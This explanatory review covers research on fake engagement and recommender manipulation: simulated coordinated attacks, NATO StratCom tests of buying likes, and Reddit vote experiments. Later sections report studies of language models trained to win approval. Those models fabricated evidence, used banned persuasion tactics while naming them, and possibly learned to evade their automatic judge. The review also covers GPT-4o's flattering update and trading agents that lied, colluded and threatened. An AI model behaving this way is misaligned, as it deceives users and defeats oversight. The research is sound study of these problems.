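$$P=\frac{\text{places filled by targets}}{\text{all places in ordinary users' lists}},\qquad \text{lift}=P_{\text{coordinated}}-P_{\text{matched}}$$

A recommender that picks items at random gives the targets about 4% of its recommendations, because 40 of the 1,000 items are targets. This share is the same with or without the coordinated accounts, so the lift is zero. A lift of 0.1 means that the coordinated activity raised the targets' share by 10 percentage points, excluding recommendations shown to the coordinated accounts.

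Under random ranking the lift was indeed about zero on all three datasets, while under the two rankings that use past activity it was positive on all three. Popularity ranking, which orders items by accumulated activity, gave a lift of 0.470 on LastFM and 0.141 on MovieLens. The other, which Li and colleagues call feedback ranking, combines popularity with freshness, quality, the user's own interests and the behaviour of other users. Its lift was 0.394 on LastFM and 0.156 on MovieLens. Using personal information therefore did little to reduce the lift, and on MovieLens the lift was slightly higher under feedback ranking than under popularity ranking.

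These results come from the stronger of two attacks, in which the accounts concentrated 1,120 interactions on shared targets within short periods. With 200 accounts and ten places at each of 30 steps, the feeds have at most 60,000 places. A lift of 0.470 therefore means up to 28,000 extra appearances, or about 25 for each fake interaction. The corresponding figure for MovieLens under popularity ranking is about eight per fake interaction.

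The weaker attack spread its activity across accounts and time, and it achieved less. But it also used only 552 interactions, about half as many, so the comparison can't show whether acting together makes fake accounts more effective.

A popularity ranking cannot recognise fake activity, so we should expect fakes to affect it. The size of the effect is more informative, and it depends on how much real activity the fakes compete with. A thousand interactions is a lot in a simulation with 200 users. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues raised the number of users to 1,000 while holding the fake activity constant, and the lift on LastFM fell. An attacker on a larger platform could also buy more fake activity, so we can't use either result to estimate the lift on a real platform.

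The dataset mattered at least as much as the ranking. The earlier version reports lifts of only 0.025 and 0.031 on the news data, against 0.451 and 0.313 on the music data. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that popularity lasts in music because people play the same artists again and again, while news goes stale before fake activity can build on itself.

None of the runs adds 1,120 extra interactions from ordinary users, so the experiment shows that fake reactions have some effect, but not how much they count relative to real ones.

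### How much depends on the invented users

Li and colleagues modeled user behavior with a formula that calculates the probability of each reaction from the user's match with an item, the item's emotional intensity, its popularity and several other factors. They did not fit the main formula to real clicks, and they used the same one for news, films and music.

Invented reactions have a limited effect on the lift, because it is measured on each list before anyone reacts to that list. They can still affect later lists. If simulated users like the targets too readily, they will continue the promotion that the fake accounts began.

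Li and colleagues also replaced part of the formula with judgments from GPT-5 nano, a small language model from OpenAI. In two tests on the news data, the model's scores agreed only moderately with the formula's, with rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.44. When the model scored items for all the opinion leaders, a group of influential simulated users, the lift was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. That test lasted three steps instead of 30, so it is weak evidence about a loop that takes time to build. Still, the results show that two plausible ways of simulating the same users can disagree considerably.

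### Recommenders that learn tastes

Popularity and feedback ranking are formulas that a person can read. For recommenders that learn similarity from data, the results are more mixed.

Matrix factorisation is a standard method that gives each user and item an embedding and predicts a reaction from how well the two embeddings fit. In the earlier version of the paper, a plain form of it had a lift of 0.259 on LastFM under the stronger attack. A variant that learns to rank items a user chose above items the user ignored had a lift of 0.015. Both were close to zero on the other two datasets. So the effect of the same fake activity in the same data can depend heavily on what the designers train the model to do.

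Li and colleagues tested LightGCN, a graph model, more thoroughly. It represents users and items as points, links each user to the items they have interacted with, and passes information along the links. The researchers chose nine films from MovieLens: three obscure, three moderately popular and three popular. They promoted one film at a time with fake profiles, whose number ranged from 5% to 30%. Each profile linked the chosen film to 20 popular ones.

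There was essentially no lift up to 15%, and at 20% it was 0.002 or less. At 25% it rose to about 0.035 for all three groups of films and was positive in all 45 runs. It was about the same at 30%. One film can take only one place in each list, so if the lists had ten places, as in the main experiments, the most a film could reach is 0.1, and a lift of 0.035 means it appeared in roughly a third of the lists.

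Fake profiles that liked only the target had almost no effect at any level. The effect came from the links to popular films, which connected the target to the real people who had watched those films. This fits the idea that fake accounts gain influence by first behaving like an ordinary audience.

A separate test on a smaller set of film ratings shows how suddenly the effect can arrive:

| Fake profiles | Places the target climbed | How often it reached the top 20 | Recall (accuracy on real choices) |
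|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.070 |
| 5% | 1,253 | 0% | 0.074 |
| 10% | 1,375 | 5% | 0.071 |
| 20% | 1,418 | 97% | 0.070 |

A static test of the target's position would have shown the attack to be a great success at 5% fake profiles, when the film had not yet appeared in anyone's top-20 list. The recall figures in the last column are more worrying for an engineer. Recall is the share of users' real choices that the recommender lists, and it was the same with 20% fake profiles as with none, so anyone who watched only recall would not have noticed the attack.

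The jump occurred at different levels in the two tests. At 20%, the target appeared nearly everywhere in the smaller dataset but almost nowhere in the larger one. Li and colleagues call the larger test a screening exercise, with five seeds and one way of choosing the popular films, and warn against treating 25% as a general threshold.

### What changing the ranking achieved

Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the lift by changing the scores. The figures below come from the earlier version of the paper and are averages over six combinations of dataset and ranking, each under the stronger attack. The reduction is the fraction of the targets' share that the change removed.

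| Change to the ranking | Average reduction | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| All penalties combined | 85% | Labels that only the simulator has |
| Penalty for low credibility | 78% | Labels that only the simulator has |
| Penalty for synchronised activity | 71% | When each account acted |
| Less weight on popularity | 30% | Activity counts |
| Penalty for similar content | −13% | Similarity between items |
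| More varied lists | −26% | Similarity between items |

The credibility penalty works so well because it uses information from the simulation that effectively identifies the target items. No platform has that information, so the top two rows are upper limits.

The result for the penalty on synchronised activity is the most useful, because a platform does have records of when its accounts act. The penalty lowered the targets' share in all six settings and only slightly changed users' click rate. But the attack in these tests was synchronised, and the simulation measured synchronisation without error. A seller who learned of the penalty could spread the likes over a week. On a real platform, the penalty would also apply to fans who react within minutes of a new song's release.

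Reducing the weight on popularity was less selective, since it also lowered the ranking of items that people really liked, and its effect varied widely between settings. Making lists more varied did harm on average. It removed some of the targets' competitors without lowering the targets' own scores, so the targets' share grew.

The six changes were less effective than average for popularity ranking on LastFM, where fake activity had gained the most. The best of them cut the targets' share there by only 27%.

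A milder version of the same remedy is to give the ranker a risk signal to weigh against other factors. In the earlier version of the paper, the feedback ranking and the simulated users both received a noisy risk score, which was drawn differently for targets than for other items. The later version withheld it from both. The lift under feedback ranking was 0.313 on LastFM and 0.098 on MovieLens with the score, and 0.394 and 0.156 without it. Popularity ranking never uses the score, and its lift differed much less between the two versions, from 0.451 to 0.470 on LastFM and from 0.133 to 0.141 on MovieLens.

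The signal seems to have removed about a fifth of the lift on LastFM and over a third on MovieLens. This compares two versions of a paper, which may differ in other ways, so it is not a clean experiment. By contrast, the credibility penalty, which relies on the same kind of label, removed over 98% of the targets' share in several feedback-ranking cases when combined with the others. A likely reason for the gap is weight, since a ranker can have information about authenticity and still let most of the fake activity through if popularity counts for more.

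### Directed engagement that improves a feed

CoSimRec treats coordinated activity as an attack, but people also coordinate for reasons many users would approve of. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. Some did this for an organised cause. Readers on TikTok, for example, have campaigned to boost books by marginalised authors.

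Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that has data on only part of people's preferences and simplifies them into a few main patterns. If most users like popular items and a minority likes niche ones, the simplification can erase the minority's pattern, so the minority receives popular items it doesn't want. Some majority users can prevent this by agreeing to rate a niche item higher than they really like it. If they exaggerate enough, the niche pattern survives, but if they exaggerate too much, the system treats them as minority users and their own recommendations get worse. Between these limits, the minority gets better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones.

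One experiment used reading histories from the book site Goodreads and a small language model trained to recommend young-adult books. When 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books added niche titles to their shelves, recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. That participation rate is far higher than a real campaign could expect.

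A campaign directs these readers, so their engagement is not authentic, but it helped the recommender estimate more accurately what a neglected group wanted. A penalty for synchronised activity would probably suppress this campaign along with the bought likes.

### Training language models to win approval

The rankers in these simulations can only reorder what others have made, but a language model writes the item itself. Training that rewards approval and ignores truth can therefore change how truthful the item is. In the following experiments, truthfulness is the quality the proxy metric leaves out.

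In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience in three markets. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive and to stay faithful to the source.

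For each source the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different life stories, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways:

- **Winners only.** The model learns to reproduce the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote before that message.
- **Winners and comments.** The model also learns to predict what each of the twenty people said about the two messages, which could teach it why a message won.

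The audience chose without seeing the source, so by design their votes did not depend on whether a pitch was true. A pitch that called a watch case "silicone" would win the same votes whether or not the case was silicone.

El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new sources in each market. They measured success by win rate, which is how often the trained model's message beat the untrained model's. They used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to check the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the speeches and posts for unsupported numbers. In the table, the gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

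| Market and model | Flagged before training | Winners only: gain, flagged | Winners and comments: gain, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | +0.1, 1.43% | +0.5, 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | +6.3, 2.41% | +5.9, 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | +2.4, 6.97% | +3.0, 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | +4.2, 6.41% | +4.9, 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | +5.4, 3.97% | +7.5, 4.79% |
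| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | +2.8, 6.64% | +2.4, 5.53% |

False or unsupported claims became more common in ten of the twelve comparisons. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where flagged messages rose from about 17 to about 49 in 1,024. One trained model said 80 people died in a bombing where the source article gave at least 78. Populist language in the speeches and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also increased for both models.

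The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than it was by combining figures from different trained models. The 6.3% rise in sales comes from training Llama on winners only, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from adding comments to the training. For elections, the gain comes from Llama and the harms from Qwen. Only the social media figures describe a single trained model. The percentages are also relative, so a 57% rise in misrepresentation by Qwen meant about five more pitches in 1,024 contained misrepresentation, with almost no gain in sales.

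Llama's social media posts moved the opposite way, winning more often while containing fewer unsupported numbers, with flagged posts falling from about 80 to 57. Leaving truth out of the reward evidently doesn't always make posts less truthful. Llama began with by far the highest rate of unsupported numbers in that market, so the audience may have preferred posts without them.

### How far the result holds up

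El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of a life story. Approval still rose, in most cases by more than before. The harms were less consistent. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, while election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%. Social media disinformation rose sharply for one of the four trained models and fell for the other three.

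The test for disinformation is also crude. It checks whether a message contains a number that the source does not, so it would flag a harmless calculation and miss an invented quotation. El and Zou checked 20 examples by hand for each of their five tests, and the automatic labels matched theirs on 18 of 20 in four tests and on 16 in the fifth. Samples this small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent, which would be as large as some of the rates in the table. A constant false-alarm rate would not explain an increase, but training may have changed the messages' style in ways that caused more false alarms.

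El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so the cause is less certain. Training a model on its own writing might increase invented details whatever the audience preferred. The audience's choices are the more natural explanation where gains were large, as in Qwen's social media posts, but they can hardly explain the results for Qwen's sales pitches.

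El and Zou showed that the persuasive gain also held with real people. In an online survey with 38 valid respondents, the trained Llama's sales pitches won 520 of 925 choices against the untrained model's, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% from the simulated audience. Their significance test overstates the certainty because it treats the 925 choices as independent, although they came from a few dozen people judging 49 pairs. The survey also didn't test whether the false claims helped the pitches win.

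### A closer test of whether fabrication pays

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting where invented claims are easier to identify. It takes 1,221 criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court and gives each a fixed list of evidence. One language model plays a prosecutor and has three turns to persuade a second model, which plays a juror, to convict. Anything the prosecutor presents as evidence counts as a fabrication if the list doesn't support it.

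Wei and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The reward was the change in the juror's belief plus a small bonus for correct formatting:

$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability of convicting, $\mu_3$ is the probability after the third turn, and $r_f$ is the formatting score. The formula doesn't include the evidence list, so a shift from 0.1 to 0.9 earns 0.8 whether the prosecutor used real evidence or invented it.

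Training made the models more persuasive. With a stubborn juror who began at 0.1, the smaller model's average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 and the larger one's from 0.37 to 0.86. Fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also fabricated more when Wei and colleagues tested them on tasks they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

El and Zou could only report gains alongside harms, but Wei and colleagues checked which tactics were associated with success. They classified 8,800 conversations by the persuasive tactics used and adjusted for the difficulty of the case and the model's instructions. The tactics most strongly associated with conviction included fabrication, distortion of real evidence and pressure on the juror to change its belief, as well as several honest tactics, such as logical argument. The reward therefore didn't require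 dishonesty, but it treated honest and dishonest tactics alike, and training favoured dishonest tactics that worked and were easy to find. These findings are correlations, and the juror was a language model that may be more gullible than a person.

Some fabrications weren't deliberate lies, since the models sometimes accepted their own invented claims as true when Wei and colleagues asked about them. They accepted more of these claims as training went on, and more again when they answered as the prosecutor. But ignorance wasn't the main obstacle to honesty, because training the models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly hardly changed the number of dishonest or coercive strategies per case. Similarly, a platform can identify fake accounts and still count their likes in the ranking score.

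Instructions that listed honest and dishonest strategies helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued. The models used prohibited strategies even while referring to them in their written reasoning. A direct penalty was more effective. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each dishonest or coercive strategy that an automatic judge found, and these strategies fell by about 55% in both models.

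With the penalty, the juror's shift in belief grew by 27% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger, compared with roughly 76% and 132% when the models were trained on persuasion alone. First showing the models honest examples written by a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini, raised these gains to 31% and 49% and reduced dishonesty further. Distortions of the facts were harder to reduce than coercion. The same automatic judge supplied the penalty and measured the improvement, so the models may have learned partly to avoid what that judge detects.

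Models can also be dishonest in a market where nobody has trained them to win. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents' instructions were to make a profit and didn't mention honesty. About 12.6% of the emails contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat, with false claims the most common. The odds of such an email were 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock. Researchers who tested a model only after competitive training would attribute to the training some dishonesty that was there before. El and Zou, and Wei and colleagues, avoid this by measuring the same models before and after training.

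### Thumbs-up feedback and GPT-4o

A similar problem reached ChatGPT's users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the underlying model, GPT-4o. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

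OpenAI trains such models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the new signal probably also encouraged sycophancy. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

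The tests before release looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model based on the positive test results. The trial measured approval, which the new signal also rewarded, so it was very unlikely to expose a fault that users approved of.

OpenAI's account is weaker evidence than an experiment. The company gave no figures for the size of the effect and called its account an early assessment. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI did not report how the model would have behaved without the thumbs-up signal. But unlike in the laboratory studies, the reward did include other qualities, and a quality can decline when its weight falls relative to the rest, even if it remains in the reward.

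### Admitting a defect and producing one

The simulated feeds and the language models both have a score that ignores a quality people care about, but the quality suffers for different reasons. In CoSimRec, the damage begins when coordinated accounts supply fake reactions, which the rankers do not create but also do not discount. In the matched runs, where those accounts are inactive, the rankers use the same score and none of the extra exposure occurs.

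Training a language model can reduce authenticity without an attacker. The model tries many messages, and training strengthens those that win, so if false claims win more often, they will become more common. In the mathematical models, by contrast, authenticity in a ranker drifts until outsiders lower it. Llama's social media posts show that training may also increase authenticity.

Discounting coordinated activity helped in the simulated feed because the defect was in the reactions. El and Zou's markets need a different remedy, because the audience's preferences were sincere and the defect was in the messages. For example, someone could train a model to write posts that win likes and publish them on a platform that ranks by likes. Every like might come from an interested person, so a system that perfectly discounted fake reactions would still promote the posts.

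## Experiments that buy fake engagement on live platforms

CoSimRec uses invented users and an invented platform. Researchers can study real ones by buying likes from sellers and watching what happens on Facebook or TikTok. The drawback is that outsiders see only what a platform displays, such as the number of likes under a post, and not whether the ranking used those likes.

Most experiments that buy fake engagement are removal tests, which measure how much fake engagement, or how many fake accounts, a platform deletes. A ranking test would measure whether the purchase changes what uninvolved people see. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research group in Riga, has run the longest series of removal tests, with six rounds since 2019. A few other experiments add votes to posts and measure what follows, which comes closer to testing the ranking.

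### What €252 bought in 2025

For the sixth round, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) set up 28 accounts between September and November 2025, four on each of seven platforms. The platforms were Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, TikTok, VKontakte (a Russian social network) and Bluesky (a smaller rival to X). They published 126 posts on non-political subjects and ordered engagement for them from ten sellers. For €252 they received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, averaging about a quarter of a cent each. They traced this engagement to 30,011 fake accounts.

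They counted the fake engagement still online after four weeks and checked the accounts after five. The table gives both results and the engagement figures from earlier rounds, all as percentages.

| Platform | Left in 2020 | Left in 2021 | Left in 2022 | Left in 2024 | Left in 2025 | Accounts removed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (Twitter) | 74 | 83 | 82 | 62 | 43 | 82 |
| YouTube | 97 | 92 | 90 | 79 | 56 | 55 |
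| VKontakte | – | 100 | 100 | 99 | 70 | 96 |
| Facebook | 97 | 99 | 99 | 93 | 79 | 39 |
| Instagram | 92 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 84 | 22 |
| TikTok | 100 | 85 | 97 | 100 | 68 or 83 | 4 |
| Bluesky | – | – | – | – | 100 | 55 |

The centre's publication gives two 2025 figures for TikTok, 68.13% in its table and 83.13% in its text. The higher figure fits the text's description of TikTok as one of the weaker platforms, alongside Instagram. The lower one would put TikTok ahead of Facebook and VKontakte. Either figure is an improvement on 2024, when almost everything stayed up.

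### Whether platforms are getting better at removal

Platforms' removal of purchased engagement got worse after 2019 before it improved. In the first round, in 2019, NATO StratCom COE paid €300 for about 54,000 reactions and followers on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, and four in five were still online after four weeks. *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* (Fredheim, Bay and colleagues, 2023) reports that 93% of the purchases in the 2022 round were still online across six platforms. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) puts the figure at 86% in 2024. A simple average of the 2025 rates for the four original platforms is 66%, somewhat better than in 2019.

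Account removals seem to have improved much more. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts in 2025, against 13% in 2024, 14% in 2022 and about 20% in 2021. The centre's earlier publications gave higher averages of 15%, 16% and 25% for the same rounds. The lower figures are probably a mistake, because they match the sum of the rates for the six platforms in those rounds divided by seven, the number of platforms in 2025. The improvement is large on either set of figures, since the same six platforms also averaged about 50% in 2025.

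Almost half of that improvement came from VKontakte, which removed 2% of the accounts in 2024 and 96% in 2025. About another quarter came from YouTube, which went from 2% to 55%, while TikTok hardly changed.

These comparisons are rough. The centre used five sellers in 2022, six in 2024 and ten in 2025, and a change of sellers alone can change a platform's rate. The samples are also small, with 44 posts in each of the 2022 and 2024 rounds and an average of 18 per platform in 2025.

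### Deleted accounts whose likes remained

VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts it could have deleted, yet 70% of the fake engagement remained. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues confirm that engagement from deleted accounts stayed active. If VKontakte had removed each account's reactions along with the account, and every account had supplied the same amount of engagement, only about 4% would have remained.

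In 2021, VKontakte removed 71% of the accounts that had delivered fake engagement but left 99.96% of the engagement in place. In 2025, Bluesky removed 55% of the accounts but none of the engagement they had delivered. TikTok, by contrast, removed only 4% of the accounts but between 17% and 32% of the engagement.

Researchers can't trace every reaction to an account. In 2024, for instance, they could trace only the commenters on YouTube and TikTok. But gaps in tracing would have to be enormous to explain the VKontakte result, and they wouldn't explain why reactions from accounts known to be gone were still displayed.

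If platforms were compared only by account removals, VKontakte would come first and X second, although X removed almost twice as large a share of the fake engagement. Neither figure shows whether the platforms' ranking systems still counted the fake likes that remained.

The centre also did not measure how many real accounts and real likes the platforms deleted by mistake, so a platform could get a perfect score by deleting everything. This matters most for VKontakte. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues say its sudden success could fit with wider efforts to strengthen digital control, although their experiment can't establish the cause.

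### What happened after someone reported the fakes

TikTok was the only platform to discuss the 2025 findings with the centre. After the researchers shared a sample of the manipulated posts, the fake activity on those posts disappeared, but similar activity on the other manipulated posts stayed up.

So TikTok could remove this kind of engagement once someone pointed it out, but its routine systems had not done so. There are at least two possible reasons. The systems may not have detected the activity, in which case human reviewers identified it. Or they may have detected it and scored it as too minor to act on, in which case TikTok could have been discounting the likes in its ranking all along.

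How a company handles posts that a NATO-accredited centre has sent it is poor evidence of how it handles other posts, so a platform auditor needs to withhold some posts from the company, as happened here.

Ordinary user reports achieved less. Five weeks after the purchase, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts. Facebook removed nearly a quarter within five days, the best result of any platform, while X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. X and VKontakte had already removed most of the accounts by then, and the rest were probably the hardest for their systems to identify, which would make the low rates weaker evidence of poor enforcement. In 2022, Fredheim and colleagues understood from the platforms that they tend to wait until an account has received a threshold number of reports.

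### What fake engagement costs

In 2025, €10 bought 156,000 fake views on X. Comments cost several times as much as likes or views, probably because they take more work. To compare platforms, the centre prices a standard basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 100 followers and 1,000 views. X had the most expensive basket in 2025 and Bluesky the cheapest. Facebook's was the most expensive in 2022 but got cheaper in both rounds since.

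Fake accounts are also cheap. In 2025, the average price ranged from just under 1 cent for an Instagram account to about 72 cents for a VKontakte account. VKontakte account prices rose more than those of any other platform that year, which fits with VKontakte's mass deletions.

Fredheim and colleagues treat rising prices as a strong sign that a platform is fighting manipulation effectively, because sellers have to replace the accounts it removes and pass the cost on. This reasoning is sound, and X, which removes the most engagement, has the highest prices, but demand also affects prices. Buyers would pay more for fake likes if a platform's ranking responded strongly to them, so a high price could also be a sign that the ranking is easy to manipulate.

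People keep buying fake engagement, which is some evidence that it benefits them. With help from Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues traced their own cryptocurrency payments and found that one seller, apparently based in Russia, had received about $265,000 at a single address since September 2023. A British seller had received about $124,000. The researchers could link only four of the ten payments to a seller's address, so total sales are unknown.

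The benefit to buyers is less clear. An influencer who wants to impress a sponsor needs a high follower count even if no ranking system uses it. In 2019 the centre estimated that more than 90% of purchases were commercial, and many of those buyers may have been paying to look popular rather than to rank higher.

### When the platform distributes the material

The 2025 round also included paid advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube. Platforms show advertisements to users for a fee, so the researchers could reach people without fooling a ranking system. Campaigns run from purchased fake accounts brought 206,234 views and 200 likes for €130. That is about 63 cents per thousand views, roughly ten times the price of fake views on X, but the platforms delivered these views themselves, so the viewers presumably included real people.

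This test shows that a person with a false identity can pay for reach on these platforms. Because the views were authentic, it provides little evidence about whether fake reactions change a ranking.

The researchers then spent €121 on fake comments for the same advertisements. After three days, Instagram displayed 340% of the number they had ordered, X about 25%, YouTube 21%, Facebook less than 1% and TikTok none. Facebook and TikTok had left most of the fake engagement on ordinary posts in place, so they may guard advertisements more closely, or the sellers may have failed to deliver the comments. The researchers did not run matching advertisements without fake comments, so it is unclear whether the comments made the platforms show an advertisement more widely.

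The cost of this test is also uncertain. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give €252 as the total for the advertising test, which matches the sum of €130 and €121 apart from rounding, but they give the same total for the engagement on the 126 posts. The comment totals are suspiciously close, at 17,442 for the advertisements and 17,553 for the posts. One set of figures may include part of the other, so the average price of a quarter of a cent is only approximate.

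### What a removal test cannot show

The share of fake likes that remain on a post doesn't show whether the ranking system used them, and neither does a count of deleted accounts. If 83% of the purchased likes remain, the purchase may have put the post in front of thousands of people, or it may only have raised the displayed like count.

The test can also overrate platforms because it measures removal only at four weeks, so a platform that deletes every fake like on the 27th day gets a perfect score. Early removal matters more because sellers deliver fast. About 76.5% of the engagement ordered in 2025 arrived within three days, down from 96% in 2024. In 2022, Twitter removed all the fake likes from one post within 96 hours, but the result would have been the same if it had removed them on the 27th day.

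Platforms may silently discount fake engagement instead of removing it. Fredheim and colleagues write that platforms have come to focus less on keeping commercial manipulators out and more on "reducing the reach and impact of their posts". If so, a removal test measures something that platforms now give less priority. Fredheim and colleagues reply that this cheap activity leaves a very specific footprint, and that algorithms which miss it are unlikely to catch a more determined actor. That is a good argument if the algorithms did miss it, but likes that are still on display don't prove that they did. Fredheim and colleagues also say that judging the platforms' approach would take more data.

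A visible count is a poor guide to what a company uses internally. *Understanding the Detection of View Fraud in Video Content Portals* (2015) reports that YouTube kept two counts for the same video, a public one and one for views that earned advertising money. The second count included at least 75% more of the researchers' fake views than the first. YouTube has probably changed its systems since then, but a platform that kept two counts could keep a third for ranking.

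The centre's posts were also unsuited to showing an effect on reach. For ethical reasons, the researchers design their purchases to have little impact. Dull, harmless posts from new accounts would be unlikely to spread even on a platform that counted every fake like in full. The researchers also bought views along with likes, so they could not use the view counts to find out how many real people had seen a post.

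The 2020 round came closer to ordinary use because some of the posts had a real audience. With the agreement of US senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Murphy, NATO StratCom COE tested their verified accounts during the presidential election. The Star's *Social media manipulation affects even US senators* (2020) reported that three Russian companies charged €300 for 337,768 fake likes, views and shares, some of them on the senators' posts. The experiment tested whether a platform would block fake engagement bought for a prominent account, but not whether that engagement led more voters to see the posts.

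### One vote on a comment

Experiments with seeded votes measure what happens to posts or comments after each is given a vote that reflects nobody's opinion. Researchers choose the posts or comments at random and leave a control group alone. Because the choice is random, any later difference between the groups comes from the vote.

The best-known example is *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013). Over five months, the researchers manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote on one another's comments. They can't name the site for legal reasons, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. A fake positive vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. Fake negative votes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

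The site listed comments by time rather than votes, so a fake vote did not change where a comment appeared, and ranking did not cause this effect. People who saw a higher number were more inclined to vote the same way. The size of the effect depended on the topic and on whether the other opinions came from friends or enemies.

If a platform discounts fake likes in its ranking but still displays them, they can persuade real people to add their own. The ranking would count those later likes in full because they are genuine, so the purchase would still raise the item's rank indirectly. To prevent this, the platform would have to correct the displayed number as well as the score.

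### One vote on Reddit

Reddit ranks posts mainly by score, which is upvotes minus downvotes, and shows higher-ranked posts to more people. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment there between September 2013 and January 2014. Their program randomly gave each of 93,019 new posts an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and recorded the score four days later. They subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups.

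A single upvote raised the final score by 11% on average, and a single downvote lowered it by 5%. The upvote also made a post 7.9% more likely to reach a score of 1,000 and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. These are relative increases, so if one post in 1,000 would have reached a score of 2,000 without the extra vote, about 1.25 in 1,000 would reach it with the vote.

Most posts finished with a score of 2 or less, so one vote is a large advantage at the start, when a post is competing with others that have almost none. One vote could therefore matter even to a post that ends up with 2,000. Most of the upvoted posts gained nothing, and the gains were concentrated among posts that were going to do fairly well anyway. A few enormous scores can distort an average of this kind, but the difference between the groups was still clear in statistical tests that don't assume a normal distribution.

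Glenski and Weninger attribute the effect largely to visibility, since an upvote moves a post up the list and most votes on Reddit are positive. This is plausible, but they did not record where each post appeared or how many people saw it. Readers could also see the score, so some of the effect may be imitation of the kind Muchnik and colleagues found.

The results for downvotes support the visibility explanation. On the site where the order didn't depend on votes, users corrected fake downvotes. On Reddit the damage lasted, and it was worst for comments, where a single fake downvote lowered the final score by 37% on average. Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long discussion one downvote could hide a comment from the people who might have corrected the vote. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sites also differed in other ways, such as whether users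 had friends on them. A fake upvote on a Reddit comment did not significantly raise its average score.

Glenski and Weninger checked periodically that Reddit had not blocked their voting accounts or ignored the votes, and they were certain that all the votes counted. In a score that subtracts downvotes from upvotes, every counted vote has the same weight. On this evidence, Reddit's ranking in 2013 and 2014 did not distinguish votes of this kind from authentic ones. The votes were spread thinly over unrelated posts, though, so the experiment doesn't show what Reddit would have done about hundreds of purchased votes on a single post.

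### Posts that reached the front page

Two demonstrations on Reddit used larger numbers of votes, and the outcome in both was a post's visible position. *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting* (Carman, Koerber and colleagues, 2018) is also about visibility.

The journalists Phil Harper and Jay McGregor got two made-up stories onto Reddit's front page by buying votes for less than $200, according to SiliconANGLE's *Move over, Facebook* (2016). They didn't post similar stories without buying votes for comparison, so the stories might have gained some of that attention anyway. It seems unlikely that both would have reached the front page without the bought votes, but two successes aren't enough to estimate how often this works.

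The second was a research project with funding from Radio Free Asia, a US government-funded broadcaster. According to Vice's *Researchers apologize for gaming Reddit with fake accounts*, votes from fake accounts easily sent posts to the front page of r/netsec, Reddit's computer security section. The researchers had less success on the much busier r/worldnews, where real users cast more votes, but they could still push posts down, in one case from a score of 70 to 30.

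The difference between the two sections matches the results from the simulated feeds, where the same amount of fake activity had less effect when there were more real users.

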